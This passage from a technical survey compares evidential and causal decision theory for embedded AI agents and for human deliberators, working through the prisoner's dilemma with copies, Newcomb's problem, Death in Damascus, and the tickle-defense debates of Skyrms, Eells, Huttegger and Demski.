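In Self-AIXI, the agent's opinions about itself and its opinions about the world are separate. Meulemans and colleagues, a group based mostly at Google, combine them. Each of their hypotheses is a *universe*, λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's acts as well as for its percepts. Let w(λ|h) be the weight of a universe after history h. The mixture of universes, ρ, then yields two models:

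Self-model: ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

Environment model: ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

The sums run over all the universes in the mixture. The weights in the second line have already taken the act into account:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

A universe gains weight if it made the act more likely than the mixture did, so the act is evidence about the world. The *embedded Bayesian agent* takes whichever act is best under the environment model, so it follows the action-evidential rule. If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, acts provide no evidence about the environment, and the agent behaves exactly like one that keeps two separate mixtures.

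This update requires every act to have positive probability after every possible history, a requirement that Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. A broad prior can easily guarantee this by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a similar agent that uses a Solomonoff mixture over acts and percepts together. They show that letting acts change the weights can interfere with learning. In their example, the environment only repeats the agent's last act, yet for some sequence of acts the mixture never becomes reliably confident of the next percept. An adversary has to choose these acts, and no program could generate them, so the agent might never perform them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also find a partial remedy. A Solomonoff mixture reserves some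 probability for the possibility that the sequence stops, and if the agent rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment of this kind. They do not know whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

### Learning to cooperate with a copy

If ρ gives some weight to the true universe (the grain-of-truth condition), its predictions of the agent's percepts and acts converge on the truth, so the self-model comes to match the policy the agent actually follows. Its predictions of other agents also converge, even when those agents are predicting the first agent. Meulemans and colleagues build mixtures that meet this condition using either a reflective oracle or a new device of their own, but all the agents have to consult the same one. They acknowledge that neural networks, which can only approximate such a mixture, will probably violate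 the condition.

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players care only about the current round. They run the same program but do not know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same set.

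A player's choice is then evidence about the other's choice in the same round, in proportion to its confidence that they are copies. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating when that confidence exceeds one half. Let m be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have behaved as the two players have so far. After a run of identical moves, the confidence is

α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

Suppose α is 0.2, and a random policy defects in the first round with probability 0.6, in each of the first two with probability 0.4, and in each of the first three with probability 0.2. The players start by defecting, and their confidence that they are copies rises from 0.2 to 0.29 after one round, 0.38 after two and 0.56 after three. Because it is now above one half, they cooperate from the fourth round on. If at least a quarter of the policies, by weight, would go on defecting forever, the players'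 confidence never passes one half and they never cooperate.

So learning can make an act *more* informative, at least while the agent is still learning whom it resembles. But the outcome depends heavily on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to expect copies when nothing else is known, but a weaker one when an agent meets a stranger that someone else built for another purpose.

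A causal reasoner can reach the same result through a false belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents whose hypotheses include an environment that copies whatever the agent does. After enough identical moves, each agent comes to believe that its cooperation *makes* the other cooperate. It predicts as well as the evidential agent does, since both have seen only matching moves. But it is wrong about the mechanism, which would matter if someone replaced one of the players.

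### What a rare act comes to mean

A grain of uncertainty keeps conditional probabilities from being 0/0, but does not make them sensible. Suppose the random universe is the only hypothesis under which the agent would perform some act. Conditional on that act, the agent is certain that it is in the random universe, where the act's consequences are random. Its predictions of those consequences then reflect nothing it has learned about the real world.

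The same thing can happen gradually as the self-model sharpens. For example, suppose a delivery robot has always taken the main road because the side road was in bad repair. A crew has now fixed the side road, and the robot knows that taking it is worth 10 and taking the main road is worth 5. Its steering has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing today, in which case it will turn onto either road with equal probability and crash, which is worth 0. If the steering works, the self-model predicts the robot's choice from its past trips. After n trips on the main road, it gives the side road a probability of 1/(n + 2), a standard estimate known as Laplace's rule.

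| Trips so far | P(side road), steering sound | P(steering sound, given side road) | V(side road) | V(main road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 9.95 | 5.0 |
| 998 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 9,998 | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

After about 2,000 trips, EDT recommends the main road. The roads and the risk of a fault are the same as before, but the robot has become so predictable that broken steering is now the best explanation for a turn onto the side road. This is the earlier problem of slips, except that here it results from the robot's experience.

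Some strange hypotheses don't benefit in this way. If the steering had been broken from the start, each trip on the main road would have had a probability of one half, and twenty trips would have made that hypothesis about a million times less likely. The dangerous hypotheses fit the whole record and depart from it only now, so past data doesn't count against them and their weight depends on the prior.

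A better self-model could prevent the robot's mistake. If it had learned "I take the more valuable road" instead of "I take the main road", it would expect to take the side road, and doing so would not be a sign of a fault. But if the robot expects to judge the side road worse, that self-model can also support the bad habit, as in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example. An agent can therefore correctly predict its own action even when that action is a mistake.

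Exploration helps here as it did for the smoker. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the total reward following each act, without simulating the environment, and takes the act with the highest prediction except when it explores at random (epsilon-exploration). If the robot explored on 2 percent of its trips, it would always have at least a 0.01 probability of taking each road, and the probability that its steering was sound, given a turn onto the side road, would be at least 0.95. Exploration solves only one of the two difficulties for the agent in that paper, which still faces the grain-of-truth problem.

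Without exploration, an agent's errors about untaken acts can persist, as in Garrabrant's example of the $5 and the $10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must learn about their rewards as well as about each other, any set of deterministic policies is stable for some choice of beliefs about untaken acts. For example, an agent might believe that even the slightest change in its behavior would bring disaster, so it never makes one. It will then never discover its error, because everything it observes will agree with its beliefs.

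Cooperation between copies also depends on beliefs of this kind. Once both players cooperate every time, neither sees what would accompany a defection. They keep cooperating because each thinks that if it defected, it would turn out to be in a universe where both defect. For the limiting case, in which defection has probability zero, Meulemans and colleagues supply the missing conditionals with a *conditional completion*. They mix the true distribution v with a second distribution q that gives every act positive probability,

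(1 − ε) × v + ε × q,

and let ε shrink to zero. For an act that v rules out, only q contributes, so the answer is q's answer however small ε is. If q says that the players are copies, defecting is worth 1 and they should cooperate. If q leaves the other player's cooperation unchanged, defecting is worth 3 and they should defect. The observed behavior is the same in both cases. This is the kind of explicit stipulation that Myrvold asked for, and it moves the disagreement to the choice of q.

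### Treating one's own outputs as interventions

Pedro Ortega and colleagues take an opposing view of sequence models in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). These models learn to predict the next item in a record and can act by producing that item themselves. Ortega and colleagues argue that such a model should treat its own acts as interventions, not as evidence. Otherwise it can have what they call "auto-suggestive delusions", in which it treats its own guess as information.

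Suppose a model is trained to imitate records of an expert who can see which of two doors leads out of a building and picks that door 95 percent of the time. The model can't see which door is the exit, and each is equally likely to be, so it picks the left door half the time. If it picks left and then conditions on that choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes 95 percent confident that the exit is on the left. It should still be 50 percent confident, because it has learned nothing about the building.

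The remedy uses the *do-operator* from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which cuts an act off from its causes. Everitt and colleagues write out the difference for an agent that is uncertain about a hidden state s:

Evidence: μ(e | h, a) = Σ μ(s | h, a) × μ(e | s, h, a)

Intervention: μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ μ(s | h) × μ(e | s, h, a)

The sums run over the possible hidden states, and the second formula leaves their probabilities unchanged, as CDT does. For the model at the doors, it gives the correct 50 percent. For the delivery robot, it leaves the probability of sound steering at 0.999 and recommends the side road. Ortega and colleagues also show that designers can use factual error signals to train a system to condition on its actions, or counterfactual error signals to train it to treat them as interventions.

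An evidentialist can accept the diagnosis of the door example without accepting the general rule. The model's mistake is to apply a correlation in the expert's behavior to its own. A model that knew it was choosing blindly would give the exit a probability of 0.5 on either side, even after conditioning on its choice. It could also learn this from its own attempts, since it would pick the right door only half the time. The convergence result of Meulemans and colleagues relies on this kind of data, from histories the agent itself has produced. Until a model has such data, treating its acts as interventions protects it from a serious error. Afterward, the two approaches agree about the doors but still disagree about the copy in the prisoner's dilemma, because no amount of experience removes that correlation.

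Meulemans and colleagues decide against the do-operator for two reasons. Conditioning makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it fits current foundation models (the large pretrained networks behind most AI systems), which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. The first reason will not persuade a causal theorist, who thinks defecting against a copy is correct. The second is about convenience, and Ortega and colleagues' training method partly addresses it.

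A stronger objection to interventions is that they need a causal diagram as well as a set of probabilities. Everitt and colleagues point out that a modeler can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and treat it as chance in the environment. This can change the causal agent's recommendations, even though the probabilities of all acts and percepts and the recommendations of both versions of EDT stay the same. If no uncertainty remains in the hidden state, the causal agent agrees with the action-evidential agent. A sequence model's training records contain acts and percepts but don't label any of the uncertainty as a hidden state. Someone has to add that information, and Everitt and colleagues say that no general principle for doing so is known. They do not think that EDT is better overall, either. Judging by the utility each agent ends up with, they say that the evidential agents lose in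 the parasite problem and the causal agent loses in Newcomb's problem.

### How sampling can remove an act

In a language model, positivity depends partly on how the program turns the network's scores into text. The network gives a score to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual conversion is the *softmax* function, which gives token i the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

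where z_i is its score, T is a positive number called the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps a positive probability, and so does every finite string of tokens.

Many programs then truncate the distribution. Some keep only the k most likely tokens, and others keep the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, both methods (with k = 2 and a threshold of 0.9) keep the first two, rescale them to about 0.67 and 0.33, and give the others zero. An act by an AI agent, such as sending an e-mail, usually takes many tokens. If every wording of the act contains at least one token that truncation excludes, the agent cannot perform the act in that situation.

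The network's distribution still gives the excluded act a positive probability, so a self-model that takes its probabilities from the softmax will overstate what the agent can do. If someone feeds the network the text of that act, it can also estimate what would follow, and the program returns an ordinary number instead of 0/0. But the agent never produces that text itself, so its own experience cannot correct the estimate.

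## Whether deliberation removes the correlation before the choice is certain

The tickle defense requires a point before the choice when the agent is still unsure which act she will choose but expects to learn nothing about the hidden state from it. A positive probability for every act is not enough. If her act stops being evidence only when she becomes certain of it, EDT can no longer compare the alternatives.

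Philosophers have looked for such a stage by modelling deliberation as a process. The agent starts with a probability for each act, compares the acts, becomes more inclined toward the better one, and compares them again. Her inclination is also evidence, so it can change the comparison. If she notices that she is leaning toward taking only one box, the million is more likely to be there, so deliberation alone can change her opinion about what the box contains.

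### Skyrms's two stopping points

Skyrms built a model of this kind in 1982 to test Eells's and Jeffrey's claims. Let x be the agent's probability for taking both boxes, and let the *gap* be P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes). As Huttegger restates it, the model has two assumptions:

1. x rises while taking both boxes has the higher expected utility under EDT, falls while taking one box does, and stays put when they tie.
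2. The gap depends continuously on x and shrinks to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

The first assumption doesn't specify how fast the agent changes her mind, but this makes little difference to where she can stop. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, reports Skyrms's proof that the same resting points hold for a broad class of rules, which "seek the good" by moving toward acts that look better than average. The second assumption is Skyrms's version of the metatickle. As the agent becomes surer of what she will do, she learns more about her own beliefs and desires, so the act itself adds less information. Without this assumption the model would be trivial, because the million would keep its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and she would simply grow surer of taking one box.

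With the usual payoffs, the acts tie when the gap is 0.001, and taking one box looks better when the gap is larger. If the gap is, for example, 3.2x(1 − x), it is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided (x = 0.5), which matches a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. It falls to 0.001 when x is about 0.0003 or 0.9997.

| Probability of taking both boxes | Gap | Better act under EDT | That probability then |
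|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0003 | Below 0.001 | Both boxes | Rises |
| Between 0.0003 and 0.9997 | Above 0.001 | One box | Falls |
| Above 0.9997 | Below 0.001 | Both boxes | Rises |

Deliberation has two stable end points for x, the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. If x starts above 0.9997, it rises to 1, and she becomes certain that she will take both. If x starts between 0 and 0.9997, it approaches 0.0003 from either side. The acts also tie at 0.9997, but that point is unstable because any small change in x grows.

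So an agent who starts out undecided never finishes deciding. She is almost sure she should take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Harper suggests reading such a state as the best estimate of what the agent would do if she had to choose at once. On that reading, she would take one box about 3,199 times in 3,200. Huttegger says only that both acts are arguably permissible for her, because they tie. Even this weaker claim conflicts with CDT, which never permits taking one box.

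In this model, the stage that Eells needed exists only in two thin bands next to certainty. In the upper band, the agent goes on to take both boxes. In the lower band, she starts to favor taking both boxes, but as soon as she does, her act becomes evidence again and she moves back away from that choice.

### Eells's reply from the urgency to act

Eells answered Skyrms in 1984 by keeping the second assumption and replacing the first. In his model, as Sobel describes it, the agent inclines tentatively toward an act, recalculates the expected utilities in light of that inclination, and repeats this until her probabilities and inclinations settle. Eells added that she may feel an urgency to act, which makes her avoid indecision in the later stages. According to Khan, Eells's model also lets her probabilities jump instead of changing smoothly. A jump might help an agent whose x is just below 0.0003,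 who slightly prefers both boxes. If she jumped to near-certainty of taking both, she would skip the range in which one box looks better.

Huttegger objects that this changes the theory Eells wanted to defend. EDT uses only probabilities and utilities, which don't represent whether a person dithers or rushes. If the agent takes both boxes because of urgency, that result comes from a new theory that adds a style of deliberating to EDT. Eells could try to lower the utilities to account for delay, but they would fall by the same amount whichever boxes she took. Huttegger also doubts that urgency favors two boxes over one, and the numbers support his doubt. An agent stuck at 0.0003 is already very close to being certain of one box, so pressure to decide could easily make her certain of it.

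### Huttegger's model, in which the evidence fades separately

Huttegger keeps the first assumption but replaces the second, Skyrms's view that deliberation ends when the agent is certain of her act. Huttegger thinks she might finish examining herself and still be undecided. He also thinks Skyrms's agent stops too early, because at 0.0003 her act is still evidence about the million, and Eells had meant deliberation to remove that evidence.

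In Huttegger's model, P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) are separate quantities that move toward each other as deliberation goes on, whatever the value of x. Once they are equal, they stay equal. He calls this the *independence dynamics*.

In one example, the agent starts undecided, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the million. Each round of reflection halves the gap between these probabilities and keeps their average at 0.5. She adjusts x by a rule Harper takes from Skyrms, which multiplies each act's probability by its expected utility and divides by the average expected utility.

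| Rounds completed | Gap | V(one box) | V(both boxes) | Probability of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 900,000 | 101,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 700,000 | 301,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 512,500 | 488,500 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 500,391 | 500,609 | 0.022 |
| 2,000 | 0.0 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 0.0 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 0.98 |

She leans heavily toward taking one box at first. After ten rounds, the difference between the probabilities of the million given each act has fallen below 0.001, and from then on taking both boxes looks better. The tickle defense requires this stage, where her act gives her almost no evidence about the million although she still gives the two acts probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02.

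The same thing happens from any starting point at which both acts have a positive probability. If the gap starts above 0.001, x may fall at first, but the gap keeps shrinking and eventually falls below 0.001. If the gap starts lower than that, or the million is more probable given both boxes, x rises from the start. Once x is rising, it approaches 1, because the advantage of taking both boxes approaches $1,000. As Khan observes, the level at which the two conditional probabilities meet affects only how much money the agent expects to find, not the choice.

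Huttegger also argues that the indecision in Skyrms's model is fragile. Even if the agent stops reflecting when the two acts tie, anything that then narrows the gap slightly will make taking both boxes look better, and her leaning will start to change again. And he sees no reason for her to stop at a tie, since further reflection might uncover something relevant as long as her act is evidence. In Skyrms's model, unlike Huttegger's, the agent learns only from her own leaning, so Skyrms's defenders can reply that she has nothing left to learn once it stops changing.

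The table also shows that under this rule she needs about 1,900 rounds to get back to even odds, and someone who had to choose before then would probably take one box. Urgency, which Eells hoped would lead to two boxes, would therefore favour one box here. Other rules are faster. Huttegger accepts the idealisation because he wants to compare EDT and CDT in their best versions, setting aside the time and effort of thinking.

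At the edges of the model, one of the conditional probabilities is undefined under the ratio formula. When x is 0, it is P(million | both boxes), and when x is 1, it is P(million | one box). Huttegger fills in the missing values by continuity, using the limit as the act's probability approaches zero. That alone would prove little, because such limits can depend heavily on how slips are explained. But his argument doesn't need the edges, because the agent turns toward both boxes when x is 0.022, where every probability in EDT's formula is well defined. The edges matter more for an agent who starts at one of them. Under many rules, including the one in the table, an agent who begins certain that she will take one box stays certain, because the rule updates her probability of taking both boxes by multiplying it, and that probability is zero.

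Huttegger does not claim that the gap always closes. Deliberation may go around in circles and produce no information. The agent may also believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. She then thinks her act carries evidence that she cannot get by reflecting, so the gap may stop shrinking while it is still large, and she may take only one box. For her to take both boxes, the gap need not vanish, but with these stakes it must fall below 0.001. That is a severe demand, because the gap has to lose more than 99.8 percent of its original size.

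### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's problem is a favorable test for the model because taking both boxes is better whatever the probability of the million. Khan tries a problem in which neither act dominates. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced it, as Armendt notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). Skyrms's Mean Demon has the same form. Tereza runs into Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written in his book where they will meet, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing costs 1.

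| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

EDT, applied without deliberation, recommends staying, because Tereza expects to die either way and staying spares her the journey. CDT gives no stable advice. If s is her probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10s, so fleeing is better only when s is below 0.45. The more she leans toward either city, the more likely Death is to be waiting there, and the better the other city looks.

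Some causal theorists, including Joyce, recommend the balance point, which is to flee with whatever probability makes s equal to 0.45. This is the agent's only ratifiable option, and she could carry it out with a chance device. Khan gives the probability of fleeing as 0.474 for a Death who is right 99 percent of the time. The payoffs here give 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449, but Khan's argument is the same for either figure.

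Khan asks whether Huttegger's deliberation would bring an evidential Tereza to this mixed answer. Let a be her probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and b her probability for the same thing given that she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10a

V(flee) = 9 − 10b,

and the acts tie when a + b = 0.9. In Newcomb's problem the tie depends on the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities, so an agent who closes the difference is bound to pass it. Here the tie depends on their *sum*, and she can close the difference without changing the sum at all.

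This happens under the assumption Khan finds most plausible. The story gives Tereza no reason to trust one of her two conditional probabilities more than the other, so each should move the same distance, and they should meet at their average. Khan calls this the *shortest path* to independence. The sum stays fixed, so what she does depends on whether it starts above or below 0.9. If Death is right 99 percent of the time in both cities, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. The sum is 1, and she ends up certain to stay. If he is right about only 85 percent of those who flee, b is 0.85 and the sum is 0.86, and she ends up certain to flee.

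Deliberation doesn't change EDT's advice in either case. The advantage of staying is 10(a + b) − 9, which depends only on the sum of a and b. In the first case, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9 at the start, so the advantage is 1 point. At the end, when the act no longer provides evidence, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the advantage is still 1 point.

Other paths give other answers. If Tereza raised a from 0.01 to 0.99 to match b, she would stay, and if she lowered b to 0.01 to match a, she would flee. To reach the causalist's mixed answer by the shortest path, she would have to start with a sum of exactly 0.9 and already be fleeing with the right probability, so deliberation would not change that probability. On any other path, her two conditional probabilities would have to become equal at exactly 0.45 just as her probability of fleeing reached the causalist's figure, which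 would require two separate processes to run at precisely matched speeds. Khan reasonably calls this kind of agreement forced.

An evidentialist who never wanted to agree with CDT may prefer EDT's definite answer over a coin toss. But Tereza's beliefs are strange when she reaches that answer. She is certain that she will stay in Damascus, yet she gives Death a probability of only one half of being there, although she began 99 percent confident that he would be wherever she was. Her act is no longer evidence of where Death is, because she has stopped trusting his ability to predict it.

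The agent in Newcomb's problem can also end up certain of taking both boxes while giving even odds that the opaque box holds the million. Huttegger regards the even odds as an artifact of his simplest model, and he offers an extra rule under which an agent who is certain to take both boxes becomes certain that the opaque box is empty. The rule is harmless in that problem, but a similar rule for Tereza would bring the instability back. As she became certain of staying, she would become certain that Death was in Damascus, and fleeing would look better again. Like Sobel's cinema-goer, she needs the right probability for the state as well as independence between act and state.

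### What could bring the two probabilities together

Huttegger builds the convergence of the two conditional probabilities into his equations as an assumption, rather than deriving it from anything the agent learns. His result answers Skyrms, because it shows that an evidential deliberator can come to prefer taking both boxes while she is still undecided, and that this doesn't depend on the fine details of how she adjusts her probabilities. It gives doubters much less reason to accept Eells's claim that self-examination removes the evidence an act provides.

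Jeffrey works out a case in which learning does produce the convergence. In the chapter *Decision*, he considers the hypothesis, defended by the statistician R. A. Fisher, that a gene contributes to both smoking and lung cancer. A smoker gives herself a probability of 0.3 of having the bad version of the gene. With it, she would continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. With the good version, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Her probability of cancer is therefore about 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits, and EDT favors quitting by 1.8 points.

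Now suppose she finds out which version she has. If it is the bad one, both conditional probabilities become 0.2, continuing comes out ahead by 4.2 points, and her probability of continuing is 0.9. If it is the good one, the corresponding figures are 0.01, 4.96 points and 0.5. So her act has become uninformative while it is still uncertain, and this time the result follows from the probability calculus.

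But she reached that point by learning about her genes, so Jeffrey calls her situation only a "quasi-decision". The case supports Eells if she could learn as much by reflecting on her own beliefs and desires as from a genetic test. Jeffrey himself doubts that conditional probabilities change in this way in genuine decisions. He holds that they stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change, and he questions whether Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision.

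With his numbers, learning also need not narrow the gap steadily. If the smoker's probability for the bad version rises from 0.3, the gap first widens from 0.068 to about 0.095, when that probability is near 0.6, and only then closes. Partial self-knowledge can thus make an act more informative. In Newcomb's problem, this temporary widening would do no lasting harm as long as the gap eventually closed, but it could matter a great deal for Tereza, whose choice depends on the path.

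It is also unclear what kind of learning deliberation is. Skyrms, whom Harper quotes, calls this a delicate question because the new information comes from computation rather than perception. Harper checks one of Skyrms's models against Jeffrey's rule for revising opinions, using a game in which one player threatens another. Between two rounds, the threatened player's probability that she will defy the threat rises from 0.545 to 0.624, and her probability that her opponent will back down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. If she had changed her mind about him only because she had changed it about herself, with her conditional probabilities fixed, the probability of his backing down given that she defies him would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. Skyrms treats the learning as a black box and requires only that its results be coherent, meaning that they leave the agent open to no set of bets on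 which she is sure to lose.

Skyrms proved that coherence limits the tickle defense. If the conditional probabilities change continuously, no coherent model of deliberation brings EDT's values into line with CDT's from every starting point. In his example, the agent is certain that the Nice Demon has predicted her act correctly. She gives a mismatch between prediction and act probability zero, and she can't coherently raise it. If she did, a bettor could get a ticket from her for nothing that pays $1 if there is a mismatch, then sell it back to her at a profit once she had raised the probability. The two acts therefore keep their values of 1 and 2 under EDT throughout deliberation. By the same reasoning, an agent who is certain that Newcomb's predictor never errs can't coherently reason her way to taking both boxes, however long she deliberates. Huttegger's result still holds for predictors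 who might be wrong, because no probability then has to rise from zero. Skyrms allows that defenders of Eells's view might exclude agents with opinions as extreme as certainty that a predictor is right.

Another of Skyrms's points is harder to reconcile with Huttegger's model. If an agent is coherent, her present probability for an act equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. In Huttegger's model, every path that starts between the edges ends in certainty of taking both boxes. A coherent agent who knew this about herself would have to give one-boxing probability zero before she began to deliberate. Skyrms derives a similar result for an agent who knows that she will choose by CDT's formula. So only an agent who has not worked out where her deliberation will end can reach the stage at which the act is uninformative but still uncertain. Most people who face an unfamiliar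 decision are in that position, but the ideal agents of the standard theory are not, because they see every consequence of what they know.

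## How much evidence an act carries when the policy is known up to chance

An agent can foresee where its deliberation will end and still be unsure what it will do, if its final action depends on a random device. Suppose it uses epsilon-exploration, so that EDT never has to condition on an action with probability zero, and knows everything else about its policy. Abram Demski argued in 2017 that EDT will still agree with CDT for such an agent in most cases, because the agent can learn only the random device's outcome from its action.

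### Why only chance is left in the act

An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that runs the same policy but has its own random number generator. If the agent is unsure what the policy is, its own cooperation is evidence that the policy favors cooperating, and therefore that the copy will cooperate. If it knows the policy, it already knows how likely the copy is to cooperate. Its own cooperation is then evidence only about its own generator's output, which is independent of the copy's, so EDT recommends defecting. EDT likewise recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows the policy but can't foresee the random numbers.

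Demski gave a proof in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities for the available acts, and the proof uses a causal diagram in which the agent's choice of mixed strategy, D, is the only direct cause of its act, A. A hidden cause, such as the program that the two copies share, can then affect the act only through D. For any state S that is not an effect of the act,

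P(S | A and D) = P(S | D).

Once the agent knows D, EDT and CDT give each act the same expected utility. The proof also requires every act to have a probability of at least epsilon, and only the best acts to have more than that. Under these conditions, EDT and CDT allow exactly the same mixed strategies. Demski considers this a version of the tickle defense. It requires less introspection than Eells's version, because the agent needs to know only the probabilities of its acts, not the beliefs and desires behind them.

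The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the random numbers are correlated only with their own effects. If both copies receive the same random numbers, they always act alike, and EDT recommends cooperating no matter how well the agent knows its policy.

A little foresight can be enough to restore the disagreement. Suppose Newcomb's predictor foresees the random numbers with probability s and otherwise predicts the policy's usual act. Whichever act that is, the probability of the million is higher by s given one-boxing than given two-boxing. With the standard payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever s is above 0.001. At these stakes, a predictor who foresees the random numbers one time in 500 would be enough to produce a disagreement, although Demski described the remaining disagreements as extreme cases with perfect predictors.

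### Nearly knowing the policy

Real agents rarely know their policies exactly, so it matters how much doubt it takes to bring the correlation back. Suppose the two copies each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Their shared policy is either mostly cooperative, with a 0.99 probability of cooperating, or mostly defecting, with a 0.01 probability. Their random deviations are independent. If the agent gives the cooperative policy probability c, then

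Suppose an agent and its copy share a policy that cooperates with probability either 0.99 or 0.01, and each draws its action independently. If the agent assigns probability c to the 0.99 policy, then P(copy cooperates | agent cooperates) = [0.99² × c + 0.01² × (1 − c)] / [0.99 × c + 0.01 × (1 − c)]. When c = 1, the agent knows the policy and this probability is 0.99, the same as before it conditioned on its own action, so the action carries no evidence about what the copy does. When c = 0.5, conditioning on cooperation raises the probability that the copy cooperates from 0.5 to about 0.98, because the action is evidence about which policy they share.

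| Probability of the cooperative policy | P(copy cooperates), given cooperating | P(copy cooperates), given defecting | V(cooperate) | V(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.94 | 1.08 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.04 |

With even odds on the policy, EDT recommends cooperating by a wide margin, and it still recommends cooperating when the agent is 99 percent sure that it has the defecting policy. The agent might cooperate because it has the cooperative policy, or because it has the defecting policy and deviated at random. Each of these has a prior probability of about 1 percent, so they are about equally likely if the agent cooperates. EDT's recommendation changes only when c, the probability that the agent has the cooperative policy, falls to about 0.5 percent. If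 c is zero, the copy cooperates with probability 0.01 whatever the agent does.

How much evidence an act carries depends on the agent's uncertainty about its policy relative to how often it deviates at random. Let c be the probability the agent gives to having the cooperative policy, and r the rate of random deviation. When both are small, the probability that the copy cooperates, given that the agent does, is roughly c/(c + r). EDT therefore recommends cooperating when c is more than about half of r. If c is one in a thousand, an agent that deviates 1 percent of the time should defect. An agent that deviates only once in 10,000 choices should cooperate, because the conditional probability is then about 0.91. Less random deviation makes an act more informative about the policy, unless the agent's uncertainty about its policy shrinks at least as fast.

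A record of past choices can provide that improvement. Starting from even odds, one recorded defection lowers c to 1 percent, and a second lowers it to about 0.01 percent, where EDT recommends defecting. A lower deviation rate wouldn't increase the number of recorded defections needed, because it would also make each one stronger evidence of the defecting policy.

A version of Demski's proof covers agents that are nearly certain of their policy, but they must rule out every policy under which some act is noticeably more or less likely, in proportion, than it really is. An agent could still be unsure whether its policy cooperates with probability 0.010 or 0.011. If it considered the two equally likely, cooperating would shift the odds only to 1.1 to 1 in favor of the second, and the probability that the copy cooperates would rise from 0.0105 to about 0.01052. An agent that is 99.9 percent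 sure of the defecting policy fails this condition if it gives the remaining 0.1 percent to the cooperative one, which makes cooperating 99 times as likely. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, since the table shows that EDT already recommends defecting at 99.9 percent confidence. But 99 percent confidence, which most people would call knowing one's policy, is not enough for EDT to recommend defecting.

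According to EDT, an agent that is 99 percent sure it is cooperative should defect, as the top row of the table shows. This creates a further problem for an agent that gives the cooperative policy a probability of 1 percent and cooperates because EDT recommends it. If it notices that it follows EDT, it should become much more confident that its policy is cooperative, and once it is sure enough, EDT recommends defecting. If the agent knows that its policy cooperates with probability d, defecting is better by 1 + d, so the only policy it can know it has and still endorse is to defect as often as exploration allows. An agent that can work out the consequences of its own decision rule will therefore find it hard to sustain the doubt that made cooperating attractive.

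### Treating the predictor as an effect of the act

Some correlations between an act and other events remain even when the agent knows its policy. Demski suggested that in these cases causal theorists should revise what they think the act causes. Under his proposed *Law of Logical Causality*, an agent that knows its policy must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it assigns to the act.

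Suppose Death can foresee even the toss of a coin that Tereza uses to choose between Damascus and Aleppo. If she learned that he was waiting in Aleppo, she would become more confident that the coin would send her there. Under the law, Death's location is an effect of her choice, so CDT no longer recommends tossing a coin to escape him. Like EDT, it recommends staying and saving the cost of the journey. Under the law, CDT also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor foresees everything.

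This is a strange use of "effect", since Death wrote the appointment in his book the day before. The law is more troublesome in the case of the smoker who abstains only by a slip and is nine times as likely to slip if she doesn't have the lesion. Although she knows exactly how she decides, learning that she had the lesion would change her probability of abstaining. By the law, a lesion she was born with would then be an effect of her smoking or abstaining today, and CDT would recommend abstaining to improve her chances. Demski thought the lesion would remain a cause in his own version of the case, where knowing the decision screens it off, but he conceded that a tremor after the decision might have to count as an effect. Few causal theorists would accept that. The law makes CDT agree with EDT by changing what counts as a cause, so the agreement gives causal theorists no independent reason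 to trust EDT.

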